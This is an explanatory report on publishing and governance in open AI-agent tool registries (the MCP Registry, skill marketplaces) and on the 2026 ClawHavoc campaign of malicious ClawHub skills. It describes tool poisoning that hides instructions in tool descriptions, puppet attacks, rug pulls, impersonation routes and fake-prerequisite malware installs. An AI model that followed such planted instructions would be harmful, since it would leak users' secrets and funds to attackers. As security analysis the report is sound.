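# Who can publish tools for AI agents, and how open tool registries are governed

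## How agents come to run tools written by strangers

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as searching a database, sending an email, editing a file or moving money. It acts by calling functions known as tools, which the program presents to the model through a name, a description and a list of parameters. The company behind an agent writes some of its tools, but outside developers write many more and publish them in registries, which are public catalogues that people and sometimes agents search. So an agent often works with text and code from someone neither its maker nor its user knows.

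Security researchers have described many ways a malicious tool could turn an agent against its user. Much of that work assumes that an attacker with no special standing can get a tool listed where agents or their users will find it. We call this the open-publishing premise. If it holds, anyone with a free account is a possible attacker. Otherwise, an attacker must first steal a trusted account or get past a reviewer, which reduces the threat. How far the premise holds depends on each registry's rules, which are hard to understand without knowing roughly how a tool reaches a model.

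### What the model reads

The most widely shared way to connect tools to agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents over this protocol. Despite the name, many MCP servers run on the user's own laptop. The application that contains the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, is called the host.

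When a host requests a server's tools, the server returns a list. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* includes a weather tool named `weather_current`. Its description is "Get current weather information for any location worldwide", and it takes a location (required) and a choice of units (optional, metric by default). The name, description and parameter list make up the tool metadata, and the model has little other information when deciding whether to use the tool. The protocol does not give the model the code that fetches the weather, and nothing in the exchange proves that the code does what is described and nothing more.

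The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server attach annotations to a tool describing how it behaves, but hosts must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Names don't reliably show who wrote a tool either. A tool's name is unique only within its own server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the specification advises against relying on the server's name to tell them apart.

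### The path of one request

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, trace a single request through nine steps. With the weather tool, and with some of the steps merged, the path looks like this:

1. The host reads its configuration, downloads the packages for any servers that will run on the user's machine, and starts them.
2. Each server sends its metadata, and the host pools the tools of all connected servers into one list for the model.
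3. The user types a request, say "Do I need a coat in San Francisco today?"
4. The host sends the model the request, the conversation so far and the tool list.
5. The model picks `weather_current` and writes out a call with the location "San Francisco".
6. The host passes the call to the server, perhaps after asking the user to approve it. The server's code runs and contacts a weather service.
7. The server returns a line of text with the temperature, and the model uses it to write an answer.

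The stranger's code runs as soon as the host starts a local server, before the user has asked for anything, and again at every call. The model also receives the stranger's text, first with the tool list and then with every result.

This timing limits what a confirmation prompt can do. The specification recommends, without requiring it, that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. But a prompt at the moment of the call comes too late to stop code that ran at start-up. Nor does it keep the description away from the model, since a loaded description sits in the model's input whether or not anyone ever calls the tool. (A host with many servers can load descriptions only as it needs them, which reduces the exposure.)

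A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream, and it can mistake one for the other. Tool poisoning exploits this by placing instructions in a tool's metadata so that the model acts against the user. In an example from Song and colleagues, the description of a search tool contains an instruction to read a secret, such as an API key, before searching and to pass it along with the search. The user may not be able to notice, because the host's interface shows a simplified description while the model gets the full one.

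### Servers, skills and apps

Strangers' work can reach an agent in several forms besides MCP servers, including agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a design in which every skill has a file named SKILL.md that opens with a name and a description. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the rest of the file, and then any other files that the instructions point to. Anthropic's example, a skill for filling in PDF forms, includes a Python script that extracts the form fields. The model can run this script without reading it.

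Like a server, a skill shows the model some text and keeps some code out of its view, though in different proportions. A tool description is supposed to explain a function, so an instruction buried in it looks out of place to anyone who reads the whole thing. A skill, however, consists of instructions, so telling a harmful one from a useful one requires judging what it would do, which is harder than spotting that it is there.

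The effects of a skill are also harder to trace than those of an MCP call. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, a report on a whitepaper by the security vendor Noma Security, a company can log what goes into an MCP call and what comes back, and it can log that a skill has loaded. But it cannot easily trace a deleted file or a sent email to a particular line of the skill, because the model's reasoning comes between the two.

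A platform app belongs to one company's product. The main example is the app inside ChatGPT. A user can call it by name, or ChatGPT can suggest it during a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). It is technically similar to an MCP server. OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK* describes a kit that extends MCP and lets developers write their own code, design an interface for the chat window and connect their own backend. The platform app is distinct because the company that runs the product also runs the catalogue and can decide what goes into it.

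### Where a tool is listed and where it runs

A single app store usually lists, stores and delivers a phone app, but for agent tools these jobs are often split between organisations. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the protocol's official registry as storing only metadata. The code for a weather server might be in a package on npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages, while the registry holds an entry that maps "weather v1.2.0" to that package. For Python code, the entry would point to PyPI, the equivalent store. For a server that runs on its owner's machines, the entry gives a web address.

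The registry's maintainers leave code scanning to the package stores and downstream catalogues. Before publication, they check identity by requiring the publisher to prove control of the account or domain in the server's name. They can remove a listing, but the package it pointed to stays on npm until npm removes it.

A subregistry is a catalogue that copies entries from another registry and may filter, rate or scan them. Anthropic runs one, and its *MCP Subregistry Server* explains that such a catalogue may mirror or extend the official registry. Companies can also keep private ones for their staff. The official registry's maintainers intend hosts to draw on marketplaces and other downstream catalogues rather than read the registry directly. A tool listed in the official registry may therefore reach few users until another catalogue copies its entry, even if the listing was easy to get.

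Where the code runs matters as much. A local server runs on the user's machine and exchanges messages with the host directly. It is a stranger's program that can typically read whatever the user's other programs can, unless something confines it. A remote server, such as the official one from Sentry, an error-tracking service, runs on its operator's infrastructure and responds over the web. It cannot open the user's files by itself, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and its text still reaches the model.

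Local and remote servers also change in different ways. Someone who installs a local server can pin the version and inspect it. Many people do neither, and `npx` and `uvx`, two common commands for starting such servers, can fetch a fresh copy at each run. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without the user downloading anything, so the user has no version to pin. The protocol also allows a server's list of tools to change, and a host receives notice of a change only if it has subscribed to such notices.

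In a rug pull, an attacker publishes a useful, harmless tool, waits until users or reviewers have accepted it, and then makes a harmful change to its description or code. According to Noma's analysis, skills resist this somewhat better because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand.

### From invited partners to open catalogues

Access to publishing third-party tools for chatbots was restricted at first. OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) names twelve companies as the makers of the first ones, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram. Other developers had to join a waitlist. Plugins already worked the way tools do now, with OpenAI putting each enabled plugin's documentation into the model's prompt. A plugin's manifest had one description for the user and another for the model, so even then the two could read different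 descriptions. OpenAI's testers had already found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that the model reads.

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that combine instructions, extra knowledge and skills. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) said that anyone could build one without writing code. When the company opened a store for them two months later, its *Introducing the GPT Store* reported that users had created over 3 million.

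All of this stayed within one company's product. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the plugin stores of the period as isolated ecosystems, so developers had to redo their work for each platform. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 to end that duplication. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered local servers first and promised tools for remote ones later. With a shared protocol, one server can work in many hosts, which helps attackers as well as legitimate developers. MCP also came with no catalogue and therefore no gatekeeper, so a developer could put a server on the web and tell people how to install it.

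Independent sites were cataloguing Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers before the protocol had an official registry. Song and colleagues counted over 7,000 servers on Smithery, over 13,000 on MCP.so and over 5,000 on Glama as of June 2025. The MCP project launched its official registry on 8 September 2025. In the launch announcement, it described the registry as an open catalogue of "self-reported information" from which entries could be removed after publication for spam, malicious code or impersonation. As of July 2026, the project still labelled the registry a preview.

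OpenAI released its new apps on 6 October 2025. Anthropic introduced agent skills around the same time and made the format an open standard on 18 December. Marketplaces for skills soon followed, including ClawHub, which attackers targeted in 2026. About a year after MCP's release, Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers by then. That is fewer than MCP.so alone had listed months earlier, which suggests that many listings are dead or duplicates, although the two counts may use different definitions.

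Use has kept growing. With its specification release of 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use them.

### Three claims inside one premise

The open-publishing premise sounds like a single assumption. It contains three, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others:

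1. A stranger can get a tool listed.
2. Users or agents will find the tool and install it.
3. The tool will then run with useful privileges, meaning access to data worth stealing or the power to do something harmful.

How easily strangers can publish tools, how many people use those tools, and how sensitive the data they receive is can vary independently. A registry that accepts every submission may hold thousands of tools that nobody uses, while a platform that rejects most strangers may give the few it accepts a huge audience. A popular tool may receive no data more sensitive than a city name.

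Song and colleagues studied the same sequence, which they call upload, download and attack, and tested each stage separately. They uploaded a harmless stand-in to three real catalogues, watched 20 people choose servers from a simulated one, and ran malicious servers against five models in a test set-up. No single tool went through all three stages. They were right to avoid this, since it would have meant attacking real users, but the links between the stages are therefore inferred.

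Privileges are the hardest of the three to judge, because a tool can do harm with few of its own. The host pools every server's tools into one list, so a hostile description can steer the agent's use of a tool from a server the user rightly trusts. Song and colleagues call this a puppet attack. In their example, a malicious server never touches the wallet, but its description tells the agent to redirect every cryptocurrency transfer it makes with a legitimate wallet tool. The risk therefore depends on what the whole agent can do, and Noma's analysis suggests that this is often a great deal. Noma reports that a typical enterprise has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents, and that half of the MCP servers that can communicate with the outside world also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. Noma sells security, and its sample consisted of popular servers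 and skills, so the figures are a poor guide to what an unknown publisher's tool could do by itself. They are a better guide to what other tools the agent would have once somebody installed it.

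## How a tool is published to the official MCP Registry

The first claim in the open-publishing premise, that a stranger can get a tool listed, is almost entirely true of the official MCP Registry. A publisher has to prove control of an account or a domain, which costs little or nothing, and nobody reviews what the tool does before the entry goes live. Following one publication from start to finish shows which kinds of impersonation the registry's checks block.

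### One publication, step by step

Suppose a developer called Alice has written a weather server in TypeScript and wants people to find it. To follow the Model Context Protocol's tutorial for new publishers, she needs free accounts on npm, which will host her code, and GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their projects.

1. Alice adds a field called `mcpName` to package.json, the file that describes her npm package, and sets it to `io.github.alice/weather`. That will be the server's name in the registry. So far the name proves nothing, because anyone can type any name into their own package.
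2. She uploads the package to npm as `@alice/mcp-weather-server`. To do that she must control the npm account `alice`, and that is all the upload shows.
3. She writes server.json, a short file that will become her registry entry. A command-line program called `mcp-publisher`, which the registry's maintainers supply, can produce most of it for her. This step proves nothing either, since the file contains whatever Alice chooses to write.
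4. She logs in to the registry through GitHub. The program shows her a short code, and she enters it on a GitHub page and approves the request. The registry can now tell that she controls the GitHub account `alice`. It gives her the namespace `io.github.alice`, meaning the right to publish under any name that starts that way.
5. She runs `mcp-publisher publish`. The registry compares the name in server.json with her namespace, and then with the `mcpName` in the npm package. If everything agrees, the entry goes public and she can find it with a search.

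With a few fields left out, her server.json looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.alice/weather",
  "description": "Weather forecasts for any city.",
  "version": "1.0.1",
  "packages": [{
    "registryType": "npm",
    "identifier": "@alice/mcp-weather-server",
    "version": "1.0.1",
    "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
  }]
}
```

Alice has spent no money, and probably less than an hour if her server already worked. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* lets readers who have no server of their own copy a sample weather server, put their username on it and publish it.

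She has also accepted terms of service (Model Context Protocol, 2025) that require her to be at least 18, give accurate information about herself, share no malware, and post nothing that falsely implies a link with someone else. The malware ban covers good-faith research, so an outsider cannot test the registry's defences with a real attack without breaking the terms. But she only promises to meet these terms, and the five steps include no check of her age, legal name or intentions.

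### What the package check rules out

The npm user `alice` and the GitHub user `alice` could be different people, so the comparison in the last step requires whoever controls the package to have written the registry name into it.

Without that rule, an attacker could create an entry under their own name that pointed to a bank's genuine npm package, and so control the description and settings users saw for the bank's software. The rule prevents this because the bank's package would have to contain the attacker's registry name, and only the bank can add it.

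The check doesn't prevent copying. If the bank's code is open source, Mallory can take it, add a few lines that steal passwords, and upload the result to npm as her own package. The names in the package and in server.json will match because she wrote both. She can also open a GitHub account with an official-sounding name, and the registry will correctly confirm that she controls it. A user who sees the verified name learns which account published the server, but not whether the account belongs to the bank.

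The other package stores work in much the same way. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, a Python developer puts the registry name in the package's README on PyPI, optionally in a hidden comment, and a developer who distributes a Docker image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run) adds it as a label. The check is weaker for MCPB files, which are ready-made bundles that developers host on GitHub or GitLab. The registry requires only that the download address contain the letters "mcp" and that the entry include a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file. The user's software, not the registry, compares the hash with the file. This comparison can detect a file that has changed since publication, but not one that was harmful from the start.

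None of these checks covers the tool descriptions, the text that matters most for tool poisoning. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in its 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. The description in Alice's server.json summarizes her server, and Model Context Protocol limits it to 100 characters. The much longer tool descriptions that the model will read are inside her package. A reviewer would therefore have to open the package or run the server to find a poisoned tool description.

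### Domains, organisations and automated releases

A company will usually prefer a name based on its own domain, such as `com.example/weather`, to one based on a GitHub account. Model Context Protocol's authentication guide describes two ways to get one. In both, the publisher generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private, and publishes the other either in a DNS record (a public setting attached to the domain) or in a file at a fixed location on the domain's website. When the publisher logs in, `mcp-publisher` signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key.

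A domain typically costs about ten dollars a year, which would hardly deter an attacker who wanted a name resembling a known company's. Taking over the company's real name is harder because it requires access to the domain's settings or its website. The website is probably the easier target, since more people and more software can usually write to it. The registry also accepts any valid key it finds in the domain's records, so a leaked private key, even an old one, keeps working until someone deletes the matching record.

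A GitHub organisation is a shared account for a company or project. Any member could once publish under the organisation's name, but now only an owner can. The maintainers say they changed the rule to stop ordinary members from publishing servers under the organisation's name or overwriting existing ones. A large company can have thousands of members in its GitHub organisation, and under the old rule a thief who stole any one of their accounts could have published as the company.

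In late November 2026, a side effect of the new rule was that nobody, not even an owner, could publish to an organisation's namespace using the interactive login that Alice used. That login cannot read a person's role in an organisation. Publishers had to use an access token or GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically when something changes in a project.

Model Context Protocol's *How to Automate Publishing with GitHub Actions* recommends having GitHub confirm the running job's identity, so the publisher has no registry password to store or lose. Adding a version tag such as `v1.0.0` to the project starts the sample script, which runs the tests, uploads the package to npm and publishes the registry entry. This is convenient, but anyone who can add a tag can in effect release a new version to users. An organisation that publishes this way has to control who can add tags as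 carefully as it controls its list of owners.

### Servers that have no package

If Alice runs her weather server on her own machines and lets agents reach it over the web, she can skip npm. Her server.json then contains a web address instead of a package, so the package check does not apply. The registry still confirms that she controls `io.github.alice`, but not that she controls the web address.

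Until November 2025, a server's remote address had to match the domain in the server's name. In *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* on GitHub, joelverhagen (2025) proposed dropping this requirement, and a maintainer merged the change three days later. The change also required remote addresses to use encrypted connections. One argument for dropping the matching requirement is that many small developers run their servers on a cloud provider's domain and could never have met it.

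As a result, `com.example/weather` can point to any server address, and several publishers can list the same one. Mallory can create an entry for the bank's real remote server under her own name. The package check would have stopped her from doing this with the bank's npm package. Model Context Protocol warns people who use the registry's data not to infer ownership or endorsement from a shared address. The warning is sound, but ordinary users browsing a marketplace are unlikely to have read it.

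By late August 2026, about half of the servers in the registry had been published by this route, so the package check had never applied to them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted every server in the registry on 14 July and again on 22 August. Servers available only at a remote address rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the total and accounted for about two thirds of the net growth. Afsar points out that two counts are not enough to establish a trend.

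### What the maintainers remove

Since the maintainers do not screen behaviour beforehand, any screening they do has to happen after listing. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* is short and describes the registry as "quite permissive". The maintainers undertake to remove four kinds of entry:

- illegal content, in which they include obscene material, copyright violations and hacking tools
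- malware, whatever the publisher's intentions
- spam, such as one server submitted many times under different names, or a server that only returns advertising
- servers that do not work

The registry's maintainers will not remove a server because it is buggy, does the same thing as another server, contains adult content or has security vulnerabilities.

The last of these exceptions matters most for security. A vulnerable server is one that a third party could exploit, for instance by sending a request that makes it run commands on the user's machine. A registry that removed every such server would need staff to investigate each report, and many honest developers would lose their listings over mistakes they could fix in a day. But the exception also helps attackers avoid removal, because a vulnerability left in a server on purpose counts as malware but looks the same as an accidental one.

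The maintainers tell people who use the registry's data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation", and they concede that some entries may break even this policy. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a user reports a malicious server by filing an abuse report with the package store and then opening an issue on the registry's GitHub page. The first step does not apply to servers that have no package. If the maintainers agree with the report, they mark the entry as deleted, but its metadata usually remains readable.

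Afsar's work provides a rough test of how much moderation takes place. He randomly selected 400 servers that the registry listed as npm packages for local use, and tried to start each one once. Only 48.8% started and completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 13.3% needed credentials that he did not supply, and 37.5% failed for other reasons, mostly because they never started. Some of those failures may have been temporary, but even if half were, nearly one in five of the servers would still not work. Non-functioning servers are one of the four things the maintainers say they remove, and the easiest of the four to detect automatically. If so many remain listed, it would be unwise to assume that someone is catching malicious servers, which are much harder to recognise.

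### Why the maintainers keep it open

The maintainers defend the policy as a division of labour. When the registry launched, Model Context Protocol explained that it wanted one place where developers would publish and from which other catalogues could draw. It did not want to take anything away from the catalogues that companies and volunteers had already built. In the maintainers' view, hospitals and hobbyists have different needs and should not have to use the same filter, and a marketplace built for one kind of user can judge better than a central body what to show.

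They also lack the staff. The moderation policy describes the registry as a community project with limited capacity for active moderation. Between Afsar's two counts, the registry gained about 195 servers a day. If a reviewer spent fifteen minutes on each, which is not long to read an unfamiliar program, the new servers alone would take nearly 49 hours of work every day, not counting updates.

I find the argument about staff convincing against human review of every entry, but much weaker against automated checks. A program could try to start each local server and flag those that fail, as Afsar's did for 400 of them. The maintainers seem open to more automation. Model Context Protocol says they are considering stricter limits on how fast people can publish, AI-based spam detection and a way for the community to report bad entries. But all three are aimed at spam, and a patient attacker needs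 to publish only one server.

The division of labour also depends on other catalogues' operators examining the entries they copy. The registry lets anyone copy its data without logging in, and the Model Context Protocol project expects other catalogues to do so about once an hour, so a new entry could appear in several of them on the day Alice publishes it. The registry sets no requirements for catalogues that copy from it, so their operators decide whether to examine the entry before listing it.

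### What npm and PyPI ask of a publisher

The maintainers leave part of the code scanning to npm, PyPI and Docker Hub. All three look for malware and remove what they find, but none requires a person to approve a new publisher's package before it is published. In the MCP Registry's tutorial, the npm stage is to create an account and run a publish command.

Both npm and PyPI have become stricter about logins. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required everyone who uploads to use two-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone. npm tightened its rules for publishers after attackers took over a series of accounts in 2025. These measures protect Alice's account from thieves, but they don't stop Mallory from publishing through her own account.

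The package stores' scanners may also miss poisoned tool descriptions. They were developed to detect malicious code, such as a script that copies passwords during installation, but a poisoned description is an English sentence inside an otherwise ordinary program. Remote servers, which make up the half of the registry that has no package, give the stores nothing to scan, so screening them is left entirely to the downstream catalogues.

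### Unofficial directories

Alice does not have to use the official registry. Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and many smaller directories list servers from the public. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes such registries as open platforms where anyone can publish. It points out that listings can be incomplete when nobody vets them, because most of these registries only link to a server's files.

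Some directories borrow the official procedure, so developers who know it can publish there with little extra work. MCPCentral asks for a server.json file and a GitHub login, and its publishers use the same `mcp-publisher` program with a different destination. GitHub, which runs its own subregistry, gives nearly identical instructions in *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*.

Directory operators do not seem to read entries closely. In *A First Look*, 6.75% of the entries on mcp.so had invalid links to the server's files, and about a tenth of those on a site called MCP Store had no README. The study also found a working GitHub token, which gives access to someone's account, on mcp.so. Some developers had misunderstood a template and pasted their own tokens into public listings. These are mostly signs of neglect and do not show how many malicious servers the directories contain. But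 an operator who misses a working token on a public page would probably also miss a carefully worded malicious tool description.

Closing the directories would not stop developers from publishing servers either. *MCP-Eco* (2026) crawls npm, PyPI and Docker Hub as well as the directories to find servers, and developers can search the same places. Anyone can find a package with "mcp" in its name by searching for it, and its author can post the installation command on a forum.

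### Size and status

The official registry started small. In an early count, Alderson found that it grew from around 900 servers to over 1,150 in a week. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that it was still an order of magnitude smaller than Smithery in February 2026. Afsar counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. Kraishan's August figure of 21,643 could be consistent with these counts, because at the rate of growth between Afsar's two dates, the registry would have passed that number around 9 August.

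Some unofficial directories are larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (October 2026) collected 45,340 servers from MCP World, a directory run by the Chinese company Baidu, 30,136 from MCP Market and 17,858 from MCP.so. The sum of these numbers would overstate the total because the same server often appears in several directories.

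The registry launched in preview in September 2025, and in late November 2026 its documentation still carried a notice that the service was in preview and that its data might be reset. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published on 24 November, includes a timeline of the protocol that lists the registry's preview but no full release.

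## Open skill marketplaces and the 2026 attack on ClawHub

The official MCP Registry lets strangers publish tools, but its rules cannot show whether attackers exploit that. The clearest record of such attacks comes from ClawHub, the skill marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. In late January and early February 2026, a small number of accounts uploaded hundreds of malicious skills there. The campaign is known as ClawHavoc, a name from Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026). Koi sells companies a product for controlling the software their employees install.

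OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. It became popular very quickly in January 2026, under its earlier names ClawdBot and Moltbot. Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, reports in *ClawHavoc* that users typically let OpenClaw run terminal commands, read and change files, and use their keys to services such as GitHub and Google Workspace. ClawHub grew along with the agent, from under 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

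### How a skill got onto ClawHub

In January 2026, anyone who wanted to publish a skill on ClawHub needed a GitHub account and a folder containing a SKILL.md file. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time of the attack that the only restriction was that the account had to be at least a week old. An attacker could meet this requirement by opening an account and waiting. In its documentation from that period, OpenClaw defended the rule as a way to slow abuse without shutting out legitimate contributors.

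Nobody seems to have checked the skill files on ClawHub. *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) reports that its researchers, who normally look for malware on npm, PyPI and GitHub, found their first malicious skill within a few minutes. Many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, so even a crude automated check would have caught some of them.

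Unlike the MCP Registry, ClawHub stores each skill's files itself, so its operators can scan everything a publisher uploads and can remove a skill's files along with its listing.

Publishers can do a lot to influence how easily users find their skills. OpenClaw builds ClawHub's search index from SKILL.md and up to about 40 other text files in the skill, so an attacker can target searches for cryptocurrency wallets by writing about them in those files. Stars and downloads also improve a skill's ranking, according to the documentation OpenClaw shipped with its software in May 2026. Neither shows that a skill is safe, and a publisher may be able to inflate both.

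A skill published on ClawHub can also appear in other directories. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs one called skills.sh, where a skill's address can include the GitHub repository it comes from. The address of its *clawhub-skill-scanner* skill, for instance, contains `openclaw/skills`, a repository that belongs to OpenClaw. A bot fills that repository with skills that people publish on ClawHub, in a separate folder for each account. The skills.sh address leaves out the account name, so a user could easily mistake a stranger's skill for OpenClaw's own work. This skill offers to scan other skills for malware and shows no sign of being malicious, but Koi later found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub.

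### The uploads

The first known malicious skill of the campaign was a supposed trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. An account called aslaep123 published it on 27 January. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, and a second wave of 386 between 31 January and 2 February. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of those.

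That account published many copies of the same skills, including 28 of an auto-updater, each with a random ending to its name, such as `auto-updater-161ks`. The attacker's reason is unknown, but copies take up more of the search results, and some stay online if a moderator deletes the others.

Koi sorted the skills by disguise. About a third (111) posed as tools for cryptocurrency wallets and trading, and 34 as Polymarket bots. There were also 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, 28 auto-updaters and 17 connectors for Google Workspace. Another 29 had names that imitated ClawHub's own command-line program, including misspellings such as `cllawhub`, to catch people who typed carelessly. (Koi's categories add up to 345, ten more than its total for the campaign, so the counts are approximate.)

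The attackers tried to make the skills look real. Antiy describes 500 to 700 lines of documentation that explained functions and gave examples of use, and it suspects an AI wrote them.

### The fake "prerequisites" step

Most of the skills contained no malware. They contained instructions for installing it, presented as a routine part of the setup. For a typical skill, the attack went like this:

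1. A user finds a skill such as `youtube-summarize-pro`. A section headed "Prerequisites" claims that the skill needs a helper program called openclaw-agent.
2. On Windows, the section links to a password-protected ZIP file on GitHub and gives the password. The password keeps antivirus scanners from looking inside. The program in the file can record what the user types.
3. On a Mac, the section sends the user to a text-sharing site to copy a command and paste it into the terminal. The command displays an official-looking address, while an encoded part of it fetches a script from the attacker's server.
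4. The script downloads the malware, removes the mark that makes macOS check downloaded programs, and starts it.
5. The malware shows a fake system message to get the user's password, then copies files and sends them to the attacker.

The Mac malware could steal saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. It could also steal the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi and Antiy identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware thought it was probably a new strain of a different program, NovaStealer. Either way, an attacker who rented the malware would have needed to write little more than the skills.

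Security researchers use the name ClickFix for this kind of trick, in which the attacker persuades people to run a harmful command by presenting it as a fix or a required step. Antiy argues that it works well on developers, who are wary of email attachments but routinely install helper programs. An agent with permission to run commands might also have followed the instructions on its own, but the reports by Koi, Antiy and OpenSourceMalware document no such case.

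Six of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first report fell outside the main campaign. Three used much the same trick with a fake "AuthTool". The other three only required the user to install and use the skill. Two were Polymarket search tools that mostly did what they promised, but a command around line 180 of the code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. The last, `rankaj`, posed as a weather assistant but read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys to paid AI services and sent the contents to an outside address.

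These three skills are much closer than the rest of the campaign to what researchers usually mean by a malicious tool. The other 338 served as advertisements for ordinary malware.

### Why the counts differ

Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign because their methods were nearly identical. Four days later Antiy reported 1,184 malicious skills, including 677 from hightower6eu. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, reported 472. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem*, SlowMist's findings involved the same server address as ClawHavoc. The firms were therefore counting many of the same skills, so their totals can't be added together.

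Two more counts help explain the differences. On 2 February, VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, reported on hightower6eu alone. Koi updated its total two weeks later.

| Date (2026) | Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| 2 February | VirusTotal | 314 | Skills from hightower6eu analysed so far |
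| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Second wave, from seven accounts |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository, from twelve accounts |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Koi's running total, with over 10,700 skills on ClawHub |

The counts differ partly because they were made at different times. VirusTotal noted that its count for hightower6eu was still growing, and a day later OpenSourceMalware's count for the same account was 40 higher.

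Timing can't fully explain the difference, since Koi's total on 16 February was still well below Antiy's from 5 February. Koi scanned the marketplace as it stood, while Antiy searched the historical repository, which also held skills that ClawHub had already taken down. Koi's total would miss any skill that was added and removed between two of its scans. Antiy also found 390 malicious packages from the account sakaen736jih, which does not appear in OpenSourceMalware's list. That account and hightower6eu published 90% of the malicious packages Antiy counted.

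The firms also used different criteria. OpenSourceMalware attributes 16 malicious skills to the account jordanprater, while Antiy attributes only 10, although Antiy searched later and went further back. OpenSourceMalware's count of 386 includes two skills from the account danman60, one of which it elsewhere marks as not malicious, so it seems to have counted at least some skills because of who uploaded them. Errors of this size hardly affect the totals, but they are a reason not to treat any of the figures as exact.

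An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found far fewer likely malicious skills, 49 out of 2,556. It examined slightly fewer skills than Koi did, so it may have copied ClawHub before most of the second wave or after the first removals. It also judged skills by a general list of risks for language-model applications. One of the 49, `buy-anything`, collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself, a different sort of threat from a skill that installs a password stealer.

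Later accounts have blurred these distinctions. Tencent describes ClawHavoc as an outbreak in late January in which 1,184 malicious skills were released. But that number is Antiy's count of all the malicious skills it could find in ClawHub's history up to 5 February. It includes `rankaj` and a Polymarket backdoor, both of which Koi had kept separate from the campaign.

Most of these firms benefit commercially if the problem looks large. Koi's report ends by promoting its product and a free skill scanner, Antiy sells antivirus software, and Tencent makes a scanner that ClawHub now uses. But Koi published the name of every skill it flagged, and both Koi and OpenSourceMalware traced skills to the same server, so the main finding does not depend on trusting one vendor. I am confident that ClawHub had several hundred malicious skills at the start of February, but less confident in any exact total.

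### Downloads are not victims

The ClawHavoc attack confirms the first claim in the open-publishing premise for ClawHub in early 2026. People with no special standing listed hundreds of malicious skills there without needing a stolen account or a technical exploit.

The evidence for the second claim, that users will find and install such tools, is weaker. OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads for hightower6eu and said that some of the account's skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. On 5 February, Antiy found 60 malicious skills still online from another account, moonshine-100rze, with a total of 14,285 downloads. Those skills averaged about 238 downloads each, compared with roughly 20 for hightower6eu's, and neither firm explains the difference.

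These numbers could overstate how many people were involved. One person may have downloaded several copies of the same skill. Security firms and other automated visitors may have added to the count by fetching skills to scan them. Attackers also had a motive to download their own skills, since downloads improve a skill's ranking. Even if most of the downloads were artificial, some very likely came from ordinary users.

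Downloading a skill was usually not enough to cause harm. In 338 of Koi's 341 cases, the user also had to install a fake prerequisite, and nobody knows how many did. Koi, Antiy and OpenSourceMalware give no figures for infected computers or stolen money.

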